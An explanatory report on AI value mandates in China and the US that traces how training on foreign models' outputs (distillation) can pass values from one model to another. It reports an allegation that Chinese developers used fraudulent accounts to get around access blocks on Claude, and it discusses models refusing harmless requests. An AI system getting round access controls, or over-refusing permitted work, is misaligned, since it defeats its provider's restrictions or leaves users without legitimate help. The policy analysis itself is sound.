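# National value mandates for AI and training on foreign model outputs

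## What value mandates are and why foreign model outputs complicate them

A value mandate is a state rule that requires AI models, or services built on them, to reflect or respect values the state endorses. China has the most detailed one. Generative AI services there must uphold the "core socialist values", an official list, and the technical documents behind the rule even cover how to answer questions about Chinese history and the country's political system, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translates them. Developers in China also train their models on text generated by American models. They do this to improve their models' skills, in mathematics or programming for instance, but the text may also pass on preferences that nobody in China chose.

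One small project shows how this happens. In November 2024 a team based mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University gave hard mathematics problems to o1, a model from the American company OpenAI that works through a problem at length before answering (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024, *O1 Replication Journey*). The team picked about 5,000 of o1's outputs, favouring those that revisited earlier steps, and had a second OpenAI model translate them into Chinese. They then trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the resulting 10,750 question-and-answer pairs, all of them mathematics.

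The training also changed some of the model's answers on other subjects. When asked about keeping and charging an electric bicycle in the corridor of a block of flats, Qwen had given advice about locks and surveillance before the training. Afterwards it began by warning about fire. On three sets of 200 safety questions, its score rose from 91 to 92.5 per cent on one, stayed at 100 on another and fell from 92 to 86.5 on the third. The 1.5-point rise is a difference of three answers, so only the fall is worth much attention. The model also became a little less likely to go along with a false claim in a question.

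This doesn't prove that o1's preferences passed into Qwen. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that long, self-checking reasoning helps with some questions, while training without safety examples weakens some of a model's earlier safety training. They compared Qwen only with the version from before this training, not with a Qwen that had learned the same mathematics from another source. Still, training meant to teach mathematics also changed the model's advice about bicycles. Huang and colleagues used o1 for research, but a Chinese company that used such a model in a public chatbot would be legally responsible for everything the chatbot said.

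### How a language model is made, and when it gets its values

A language model is a program that continues text. Given some words, it uses billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, to compute a probability for each word or piece of a word that could come next. Training means adjusting those numbers.

Pre-training comes first and uses the most computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes developers running billions or trillions of examples through tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. The resulting base model has absorbed a lot about language and the world, including many opinions, but is not yet very useful as an assistant.

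Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, each of which usually pairs an instruction with a good response. If π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives response y to instruction x, training lowers the average of −log π(y|x) over the set, which makes the example responses more probable. The formula does not distinguish the correct steps of a solution from the way its author presented them, so the model learns to reproduce both.

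Preference training normally follows, in which the developer supplies pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one labelled, and trains the model towards that response and away from the other. For mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, many developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. Training recipes have recently become more complicated. Lambert and Timbers, in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (2026), note that the Chinese developer DeepSeek built its V4 model by training more than ten specialist models and then using them all to teach one general model.

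Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tried to catch the point in this process at which values appear. They took four fairly small base models, two from the American Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen 3, and paused the training at intervals to put the same 550 questions to them, on eleven subjects such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, sorted every answer into support, neutral or oppose. The average probability of each stance across a subject's questions counted as the model's value on that subject. (Two of the researchers checked 100 of these verdicts by hand and agreed with 92 per cent.)

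Most of the shift in the models' stances happened during fine-tuning, and early in it. When Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38 within the first tenth of the training. The same base model, fine-tuned on a set of instructions and answers called Alpaca, barely moved towards neutrality, but its probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. Each model moved towards the most common stance in its dataset, which was neutral in 72.3 per cent of the relevant WildChat items and supportive in 67 per cent of Alpaca's. Yet developers use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions.

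Preference training on two popular datasets then changed very little. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the data, in which the better and worse responses differ mostly in length, tone or style and take much the same side. They built a set of 9,453 prompts with responses that took opposite sides. Training on this set with direct preference optimisation, a common method, raised support on immigration by 0.53. Another method, which penalises the model for moving away from its fine-tuned state, left the stance almost unchanged. A developer can therefore change a model's values after fine-tuning, but must do so deliberately and choose a method that allows it.

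An informal report from Google DeepMind suggests the same for much larger models. Its researchers took Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash straight from pre-training, applied only the fine-tuning stage, and compared them with the versions Google had released. The two sets behaved very similarly on a range of safety tests, including how often a model refuses harmless requests and how often it complies with harmful ones. The researchers say they do not want to overstate this for other model families, and Bhatia and colleagues did not include pre-training in their study. "Fine-tuning sets the values" is probably a good rule of thumb for what happens after pre-training, but it would be rash to treat it as more than that, especially for newer training recipes like DeepSeek's.

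### Learning from another model

GPT-3.5 wrote the answers in Alpaca, an early and widely used example of synthetic data. In *Lecture 7* of a course on training methods, Lambert counts as synthetic any training data that an AI model generated at least in part. Models can contribute such data at nearly every step after pre-training by writing prompts, writing responses, judging which of two responses is better, or checking answers. Developers use synthetic data mainly because it is cheap. Lambert estimates that a human judgement between two responses costs from one dollar to more than ten, while a model's costs less than a cent.

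Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs or scores of another, the teacher. In the older, narrower sense of the word, the student learns to match the teacher's full set of probabilities for every next word. That requires access to the probabilities, and normally a student and teacher that split text into the same pieces, so it happens mostly within a single company's family of models. A developer who sends questions to a closed American model gets text back, so distillation across borders usually means fine-tuning the student on text the teacher wrote.

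Lambert explains how distillation reduces to ordinary fine-tuning. There are too many possible responses for the student model to match the teacher on all of them, so the developer uses one response that the teacher wrote and minimises −log p(û|s), where s is the prompt, û is the teacher's response and p is the student's probability for it. This is the same formula used in fine-tuning. A developer who distils from a foreign model is therefore fine-tuning on that model's responses, at the stage where, on the evidence of Bhatia and colleagues, a model's values largely settle.

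Developers can also train a model on scores from another model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek of using Claude, Anthropic's own model, to grade answers during reinforcement learning. Anthropic objects to competitors doing this without permission, but it calls distillation itself a legitimate and widely used method. Leading developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company records and government documents. It found that distillation from American models has spread well beyond university experiments in China and into mainstream industrial use. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is appealing because a team can pay for one expensive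 answer and then reuse it many times.

Value leakage occurs when one model's preferences pass to another through training data, without the second developer choosing them. The route is easy to see in WildChat, because the data includes GPT-3.5's replies to people discussing contested subjects. It is harder to tell whether preferences can also pass through material that takes no position on issues like immigration, such as worked algebra solutions. Two recent papers, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) and *Imprinting* (2026), test this.

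Qwen is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download, run and modify its parameters, whereas OpenAI keeps o1's weights private and sells access to its answers. People can fine-tune or distil an open-weight model into a derivative model without asking the original developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that the developer cannot take the weights back after releasing them.

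### What "values" can mean

Writers on this subject use "values" for rather different things, and a good deal of confusion follows.

Often they mean positions on political topics, such as whether a country should admit more immigrants, or how to judge a government or an event in its history. Bhatia and colleagues measured these positions, and the Chinese documents are most specific about them.

General moral and social preferences are broader and harder to define. They show in whether a model gives more weight to personal choice or to family duty when someone asks for advice about leaving a secure job or caring for an ageing parent. A government may have no position on such questions, but a model's tendency to favour one side across millions of conversations is still a value in the ordinary sense.

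Models also have habits about when to refuse, hedge, contradict the user, or bring up a danger nobody asked about. The changes that Huang and colleagues saw in Qwen were mostly in habits of this kind. Such habits can have political effects even though they look like matters of manner. For example, a model that declines to discuss a party leader takes no position, but it also keeps its user from learning anything about the leader from it.

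A model can change in one of these respects but not the others. A test of political positions may miss a change in refusals, so any claim about whether values passed from teacher to student depends on which of these the researchers measured.

### Where the mandate and the training data conflict

The mandate governs a model's outputs. Chinese standards also cover training data, with procedures for labelling and sampling it, but CSET reads them as motivated by concern about output that the Communist Party finds objectionable. Developers choose foreign outputs on other grounds. When Huang and colleagues prepared their mathematics problems, they excluded proofs, problems that depended on images and problems without a labelled answer, and kept those with a numerical result. These filters are sensible for mathematics, but they don't check whether the model that wrote the solutions tends to side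 with the individual or the group, or refuses too readily.

Anthropic argues that models built through illicit distillation gain the teacher model's skills but are unlikely to keep its safeguards. People who worry about value leakage expect some of the teacher's character to transfer even when nobody intends it. These views are in tension, but both could be right about different habits. A refusal to help with weapons might not transfer if no training example shows one, while a general tone of caution might, because it is present in every answer.

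But foreign outputs can also help a model comply with the mandate. Anthropic says that DeepSeek also had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, probably to train its own models to steer away from such subjects. If so, DeepSeek was using an American model to help its own models comply with China's mandate.

How much this matters depends on questions that researchers still have to answer. One is whether values leak when the training text is only mathematics or code, and if so, which kinds. Another is whether leaked preferences last. Developers under a mandate keep training after they distil, so a leaked preference may not survive. But *Value Drifts* found that preference training moved values only when the paired answers took opposite sides, and a developer who writes such pairs about Chinese history has no particular reason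 to write them about family duty or medical advice. A third question is whether the official compliance test, which samples a model's answers and looks for listed risks, can detect a preference that is not on the list.

A Chinese developer that releases open weights also exports the values in them, including the state's corrections and any remaining influence from the American teacher model. Developers elsewhere then build on those weights. If many student models learn from the same few teachers, open-weight models could grow more alike in their values even as governments write mandates to keep them distinct.

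## What China's rules demand on values, foreign data and foreign models

A 2023 regulation states the duties in China's value mandate in a few general sentences. Technical documents from 2024 and 2025 turn those duties into things a company can check, such as how much objectionable text a website may contain before developers must exclude the site from their training data. None of these documents has a rule specifically for the outputs of foreign models, so whether a Chinese company may train on them depends on a combination of rules on foreign data, purchased data, AI-written data and fair competition.

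### The 2023 Interim Measures

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) are binding rules that took effect on 15 August 2023. Seven central government departments issued them, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, whether through a chat window or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model.

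Article 4 contains the value mandate, which requires providers to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". The Communist Party lists twelve, including prosperity, harmony, freedom, equality, the rule of law and patriotism. It would be hard to test a chatbot against such broad terms. The article then lists content that a service must not produce, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, anything that harms the nation's image, separatism, extremism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information.

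Article 9 gives the provider the legal responsibility of a producer of online content, whether an objectionable answer stems from the provider's own data or from a foreign teacher model. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model (for instance through further training), and report the matter to the authorities.

Article 7 requires providers to use data and base models "that have lawful sources" and not to infringe anyone's intellectual property. The Measures don't define a lawful source. Officials inspecting a provider can require it to explain where its training data came from, so a company that trained on foreign models' outputs may have to account for them even if no outsider could tell. Where no other law sets a penalty, a provider that breaks the rules faces a warning, public criticism or an order to correct the problem. If it refuses or the case is serious,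 it faces suspension of the service.

The Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *平衡与发展* ("Balance and Development"), a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, note that the government made this explicit only after public comments on an earlier draft. They expected the exemption to lighten the burden on developers considerably and to reassure companies that use AI only internally. The Shanghai team that trained Qwen on o1's mathematics needed no permission under the Measures, so long as it did not offer the resulting model to the public.

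The exemption gives less protection to a company that plans to launch a product later. At launch the company becomes a provider, and Article 7, as worded, covers a provider's pre-training and fine-tuning with no cut-off date. On that reading, inspectors could then examine outputs that the company collected during two years of exempt research.

The Measures don't mention publishing a model's weights either. They define a provider as someone who uses the technology to provide a service, and offering a file for download is not obviously a service. A company that released weights but ran no chatbot might therefore fall outside the Measures, though this too is only an interpretation of the text.

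### How a recommended standard gains force

Services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" need a security assessment and a filing. The Measures define neither the phrase nor the assessment. National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards, supplied the missing detail in its February 2024 *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. This is a technical document, not a law, but it directs companies to assess themselves against its requirements and submit the report when they file.

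A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and has been in force since 1 November 2025. It is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which has the same English title as the 2024 document in CSET's translation. The T in its number marks it as recommended, so ignoring it breaks no law in itself, and a university laboratory can ignore it. However, its introduction lists supporting the filing system as one of its purposes, and it is meant to serve as a reference for the officials in charge. A company with a popular chatbot needs the filing and will find it hard to get one without meeting the standard.

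How strictly officials enforce it is less clear. CSET's translators doubt that the stricter parts are enforceable, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified this year, but attributes this to rules on labelling AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors, not to checks on training data.

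Some of the companies subject to this service standard helped to write it. The drafting list names about 40 organisations, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax, the latter under an earlier English name, had also worked on the 2024 document, but DeepSeek had not. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and a third company of extracting Claude's outputs on a large scale. However, the list does not show who proposed which clause, and some clauses would be awkward for a company that distils from American models.

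### The 31 risks

An appendix to the service standard lists 31 risks that providers must look for, both in training data and in what the model generates.

| Group | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | See below |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health, other |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, violating business ethics, disclosing trade secrets, monopolistic or unfair competition, other |
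| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Physical or mental health, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy, personal information, other |
| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate content, or content of no use to the user, in fields such as medicine and finance |

The eight risks under core socialist values are:

- inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system
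- endangering national security and interests, or harming the national image
- inciting separatism, or undermining national unity and social stability
- promoting terrorism or extremism
- promoting ethnic hatred
- promoting violence, obscenity or pornography
- spreading false and harmful information
- any other content that laws and administrative regulations prohibit.

For the purposes of the standard, a model upholds core socialist values if it avoids eight kinds of content, which closely follow Article 4 of the Interim Measures. The standard doesn't list the twelve values themselves, and a model could meet it without ever expressing patriotism or praising harmony. The 2024 document also required providers to check what users typed in every conversation, to steer the model towards "positive" content, but the 2025 text has no such clause.

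The list is still broad. "Harming the national image" is not defined, and its ordinary meaning could include an accurate account of a famine or a massacre. The last item covers everything else that Chinese law prohibits. But the list omits general moral and social preferences, so a Chinese model that had picked up an American preference for personal choice over family duty would not violate any of the 31 items.

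Under the standard, a model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously seek illegal content, and must answer all others. If a student model inherited its teacher's over-caution and refused harmless questions, its developer would therefore have a compliance problem. Providers must also take technical measures to bring the model's answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". That clause is about accuracy, although an official could probably use "mainstream perception" against an unfashionable opinion.

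### The 5 per cent rule

Developers must screen each source of training data, such as a web domain, a data supplier or an open dataset, before they screen the data itself. They first take a random sample from the source, and if more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy information", they may not collect anything from it. After collection they sample again, and they may not train on data from a source that fails this second check. "Illegal and unhealthy information" mainly means the 29 risks in the first four groups of the table.

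The 5 per cent threshold excludes some sources altogether. It would exclude a foreign newspaper that often criticises the Communist Party, including its football reports and recipes as well as its editorials. Developers must still filter everything from the sources that pass, by keyword, by classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) or by hand, and remove the objectionable material, so the threshold does not allow any of it to stay in.

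A foreign model's outputs are much less likely to fail this rule than a foreign newspaper's articles, because the developer chooses the questions. Huang and colleagues' 10,750 mathematics pairs would have been disqualified only if at least 538 were objectionable, and probably none were. The same teacher model might fail badly on questions about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, but a developer collecting mathematics data has no reason to ask them.

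The rule also applies to each item separately. A reviewer who finds no subversion or pornography in a solution passes it. If a preference reaches the student model through a faint tendency spread across thousands of solutions, no single solution contains a violation, so the developer can fully comply with the rule without detecting the preference.

### Foreign base models

One clause in the 2024 document did disadvantage foreign models. A provider that built its service on another company's base model had to use one that had completed filing with the Chinese authorities. Unless Meta had filed Llama, for example, a Chinese company could not fine-tune Llama and offer the result to the public.

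But even this clause applied only to the model a service runs on, not to the models that helped train it. A company that trained its own base model on GPT-4's answers was not providing a service based on GPT-4, so it could file its own model regardless of GPT-4's role in training it. The clause therefore kept out foreign weights but did not block whatever values foreign text might carry.

The 2025 standard drops the clause and contains no rule against building on a foreign model such as Llama. It mentions base models only under transparency, where a provider with a chat interface "should" disclose which one it uses. In the assessment method of the Chinese original, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), even that disclosure is optional. The change doesn't prove that foreign base models are now welcome.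 The Interim Measures still require a base model with a lawful source, companies must still complete the filing before launch, and officials may still expect what the 2024 document required.

The 2025 text also dropped another clause, which may have mattered more for distillation. The 2024 document barred developers from training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws and policies. This most obviously applied to blocked websites, but one could argue that if the authorities block a foreign chatbot, its answers are blocked information too. On that reading, the clause would have covered the chatbot's outputs on any subject. The 2025 text no longer provides a basis for that argument.

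### Training data that an AI wrote

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), numbered GB/T 45652-2025, is a companion to the service standard that covers training data in more detail. The two standards have the same publication and effective dates. When developers collect fine-tuning data that a generative AI service produced, they must record the provider, the version, the time they obtained the data and an identifier for it. They must also have a way to assess the risk of hallucination (confident false statements) and to deal with errors that could mislead the model.

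Under the standard, a developer who trains on Claude's answers must record that Claude wrote them. Training on another company's outputs therefore cannot be improper in itself, since a standard would hardly require records of something it prohibits. The same duty applies whether the teacher model is Chinese or American. The developer does not have to publish the record, and the Interim Measures require inspectors to keep commercial secrets confidential, so a company could hold full provenance records that no outsider can consult.

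The wording leaves a gap, though, because the duty covers data from a generative AI *service*, which both standards define as something offered to the public. A company that downloads a foreign open-weight model and runs it privately in its own data centre is arguably not using a service. An earlier draft, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), covered the version of the "model or service", which would have closed this gap. The draft also instructed developers to pay particular attention to risky content in AI-generated data and to attach the model's version to each sample. The final text keeps neither instruction in that form, although it adds the provider's name to the list of things to record.

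One clause comes close to addressing value leakage. It says developers should run a "value alignment" check on their fine-tuning data and deal with anything that conflicts with human values or ethics, and its examples of such data include "knowledge distillation data". So the drafters did see that distillation could bring in unwanted values. But the clause uses *yi* ("should"), while the record-keeping duty uses *ying* ("must"), and the assessment method treats the check as optional. The criterion is also "human values or ethics", with no mention of core socialist values, so a reviewer applying it seems unlikely to reject a worked solution because its author appeared to favor individual choice slightly too much.

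China has also regulated AI companions through the Cyberspace Administration of China's interim measures on human-like AI services (2026), issued with four other departments and in force since 15 July 2026. The measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to keep up a continuing emotional relationship with the user. The Cyberspace Administration of China's draft (2025) covered emotional interaction without the word "continuing". According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' briefing *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the final rules include content requirements, safety assessments, measures against addiction and extra protection for children and the elderly. The rules do not cover a general-purpose assistant that offers no such relationship, so any requirements they set for training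 data do not apply to it.

### What kind of data a foreign output is

Developers who use data from foreign sources must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data. The service standard gives no ratio. The data standard adds only that the mixing must happen within the same batch of training, again in a "reasonable proportion". "Foreign" here means from outside mainland China, so it includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. (The data standard is more exact on variety: each source of a given type of data must make up at least 1 per cent of it. If a source were a single website, that would limit a collection of Chinese text to 100 websites, so the drafters presumably meant something broader.)

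It isn't clear whether a foreign model's output counts as foreign data. The service standard has separate duties for open-source data, commercial data, data that developers collect or produce themselves, and users' input, but it doesn't mention text from a model. The table below gives one reading of the wording, and an official might read it differently.

| How the developer gets the text | Likely category | Foreign source? | Main condition |
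|---|---|---|---|
| Sends questions to a foreign company's paid API | Commercial or self-collected | Probably | Supplier's commitments, or collection records |
| Runs a foreign open-weight model in China | Self-produced | Unclear | Collection records |
| Downloads an open dataset of a foreign model's answers | Open-source | Probably, if the publisher is abroad | The dataset's licence |
| Buys such answers from a Chinese data company | Commercial | Probably not | Contract and supplier's commitments |

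The API case matters most because the strongest American models are available only through APIs. If a model's answers count as commercial data, a developer may use them only with a valid contract and the supplier's commitments on the data's source, quality and safety, with supporting documents. An ordinary API subscription sells access to a model, and an American company is unlikely to vouch for the model's answers as training material for a competitor. On this reading, most distillation through APIs would fail the standard.

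If the answers are self-collected, the developer needs only records of where and when it obtained them. The standard supports this reading to a degree, since self-collected data includes data "self-produced" by the developer and data it gathers from the internet. The developer wrote the questions, but calling the answers self-produced would be a stretch. It did collect them over the internet, though, and the data standard also uses the word "collecting" for obtaining text from an AI service. A company's lawyers would surely prefer this category and have a reasonable case for it.

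The last row shows that distinguishing foreign from domestic sources may achieve little. If a Chinese data company buys a million answers from an American model and resells them, the immediate supplier is domestic. The paperwork should still name the original model, because the supplier has to make commitments about the source. But a developer could plausibly count the answers as domestic data when working out its reasonable proportion.

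### Terms of service

When developers collect data themselves, they may not collect data that others "have expressly declared may not be collected". American companies' terms commonly forbid customers to use model outputs to train competing models, but it is unclear whether such a term counts as an express declaration.

The service standard illustrates the clause with two examples. The first is web pages whose owners have blocked automated collection by technical means, such as the robots protocol, a file listing the pages that crawlers should not visit. The second is personal information that someone has refused to share. Neither example involves a contractual restriction. The terms of service in question also restrict use rather than collection, since customers may receive and store the answers but may not train a rival model on them. Both points favour a narrow reading, under which the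 ban doesn't cover terms of service.

On the other side, the list of examples is not exhaustive, since the Chinese text ends it with "etc." The data standard repeats the ban without examples. A clause saying "do not use our outputs to build a competing model" is also certainly express. The narrow reading looks somewhat stronger for a customer who opens an account honestly and then breaks the terms.

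It looks weaker when the developer had to get around a barrier. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports Anthropic's allegation that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, another Chinese developer, used thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Regional blocks and account closures are technical restrictions on access, and a developer who opens false accounts to avoid them is doing much the same as one who ignores a robots file. If the allegation is true, the companies may have broken a standard that two of them helped to draft.

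### Distillation as unfair competition

The list of 31 risks describes the content of a text, not how it was obtained. Its commercial violations include breaches of business ethics and unfair competition, which is roughly what American companies accuse their Chinese rivals of. But a reviewer checks whether the text itself contains one of the risks, and a correct proof contains no breach of business ethics, however its owner obtained it. If the list also covered how text was obtained, every answer from a forbidden teacher model would count as "illegal and unhealthy". The source would then score 100 per cent against a limit of 5 per cent, and the service standard would ban outright a practice for which its companion standard sets record-keeping rules.

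Article 4 of the Interim Measures is a better fit because it deals with conduct. It requires providers to respect commercial ethics and bars them from using advantages in algorithms, data or platforms for monopoly or unfair competition. But that ban seems aimed at large companies that exploit a lead, not at developers that copy from a stronger competitor to catch up.

General competition law may reach further. Ye, Zhao and Lu (2026), also of Han Kun, warn AI developers that mass scraping of a public platform without permission can be unfair competition in China if it in effect replaces the platform's own service, disrupts the market, or free-rides on someone else's data in breach of good faith. Their warning is about scraping, but the reasoning extends fairly easily to distillation. A student model that sells the same service as its teacher at a lower price could be called a replacement,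 and an American company would certainly call it free-riding. The developer's best answer would be that, unlike a scraper, it paid for every response.

Copyright offers less help to either side. China's Supreme People's Court issued its first guidelines on AI disputes on 7 September 2026, but they don't settle whether AI-generated content can have copyright, according to MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026). If it can't, a foreign company has no copyright in its model's answers for a Chinese developer to infringe. Even if it can, there are still the questions of who owns the copyright and whether training on a protected work infringes it, which the court also left open.

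Chinese institutions have publicly defended distillation. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls it a widely accepted industry technique. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry responded to American complaints by saying that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. Neither statement is a legal ruling, but a government that defends distillation abroad is unlikely to treat it as an unlawful source of data at home. For a Chinese developer, losing its American accounts is therefore probably a greater risk than action by its own regulator.

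## Value rules for AI in other countries

The United States and Russia have also written values into their AI rules but, unlike China, do not require every public chatbot to follow them. The American rules cover models that the federal government buys, while the Russian law covers models whose developers want an official status and its privileges. In both countries, a developer can decline these terms and still offer its model to ordinary customers.

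Value rules for government procurement are not mandates in the strict sense, because they bind only developers who want to sell to the state, not every developer in the market. Governments can also fund their own models, which may promote local values without obliging anyone else to adopt them. Singapore, for example, funds SEA-LION, a family of open-weight models for South-East Asian languages. A mandate pushes every model in a market in the same direction, while a state-funded model adds to the variety available. The effect of a procurement condition on variety depends on how much the state buys and whether developers make a separate version for it.

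### The American order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models developed in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

Truth-seeking requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. If a user asks how many people died in a war, for example, the model should give the best estimates and mention that historians disagree. No vendor can promise that a language model will always be right, and the order told the budget office to allow for technical limitations.

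To meet the order's standard of ideological neutrality, a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Its developer must also not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in its outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A model may write a partisan speech on request, for example. The order also seems to let a vendor keep an ideological judgment in the model if the vendor discloses it, for instance by revealing the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any conversation).

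If a vendor trains a model on a foreign model's mathematics solutions and the new model picks up a political slant from them, the vendor has not "intentionally" encoded that slant. The word "manipulate" also suggests a deliberate act. The order therefore does little to prevent value leakage, even when the leaked values are the ones it condemns.

The US executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" describes DEI in AI as including the distortion of facts about race or sex and the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. Its examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers, and another model's answer that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

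### What a vendor has to show

The budget office issued its guidance on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. The memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), by the office's director, Russell Vought, repeats the two principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". It covers any language model that an agency buys, except in national security systems, where Vought only encourages agencies to follow it. It expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

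Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and known risks, user guides, and a channel for complaints about outputs that violate the principles. Large developers publish most of this anyway, and none of it shows that a model is neutral.

An agency that wants more can ask for system prompts, details of content filters and the results of bias tests. The memo mentions tests with pairs of prompts on political subjects. For example, a tester might ask the model to assess the same tax plan once as a Democratic proposal and once as a Republican one, then compare the answers. A vendor who refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, objected that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and applies weak scrutiny to existing contracts. Chinese providers also assess themselves, but against a fixed list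 of risks. The American memo sets no pass mark, so two agencies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

Two items on the optional list let agencies ask about other countries. Agencies may ask whether and where any training took place outside the United States, and what the vendor changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government. If asked, the seller of a Chinese model would have to describe the changes it made for core socialist values. Read literally, the second item also covers changes made for California. Neither item covers which models wrote the training data. A company that fine-tuned its model in Texas on DeepSeek's answers could truthfully report that it had done no training abroad.

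Agencies also need not apply the memo's requirements to a model they acquire under a free, open-source licence, although they should check it against the principles before using it.

### The purchasing clause of October 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that the rest of the government buys from, spent most of 2026 turning the principles into contract language. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was the strictest. It restored the reference to DEI and let the government test a vendor's system with benchmarks it did not have to disclose. A vendor that lost a contract for breaching the principles would have to pay the reasonable costs of removing the system.

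This draft also banned foreign AI, including any "AI components" that non-American entities developed or controlled. GSA did not define "component". Training examples generated by Qwen might have counted, in which case the clause would have directly restricted foreign model outputs, which neither the order nor the memo does.

In June, GSA replaced the ban with a preference for models under American control and allowed incidental foreign components, according to the law firm Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The new draft no longer mentioned DEI, but it barred vendors from embedding ideological judgments through fine-tuning or the selection of training data, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). Evidence from Bhatia and colleagues suggests that this restriction at least targets the right stage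 of training.

Suppliers still objected to the clause. Many resell or build on models that other companies trained, and the duties would have reached developers who had no contract with the government (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that a company that integrates someone else's model cannot guarantee its neutrality. The software industry group BSA wanted GSA to drop the duty to disclose changes made to comply with other governments' rules, or to limit it to systems specially modified at a foreign government's request. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also objected (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

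The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding ideological judgments, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively and admit uncertainty. They must also report within seven days any material change that makes the outputs materially more biased. The government keeps the right to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time. Because these tests examine a model's outputs regardless of its developer's intent, they could in principle detect a leaked preference that the order's wording would not cover.

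GSA planned to add the clause to its standing contracts in November, and formal rulemaking is still to come, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The executive order and the memo remain in force.

The clause keeps some requirements on foreign ownership and control. The main contractor need not pass these on to subcontractors for a "fully open" model, one whose code, weights and training data anyone can inspect. A model with public weights but private training data, such as Qwen, gets no exception. GSA's reasons may have had little to do with values, but the distinction is sensible here because outsiders can search a fully open model's training data for foreign outputs, which they cannot do with Qwen's.

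### Mandate or specification

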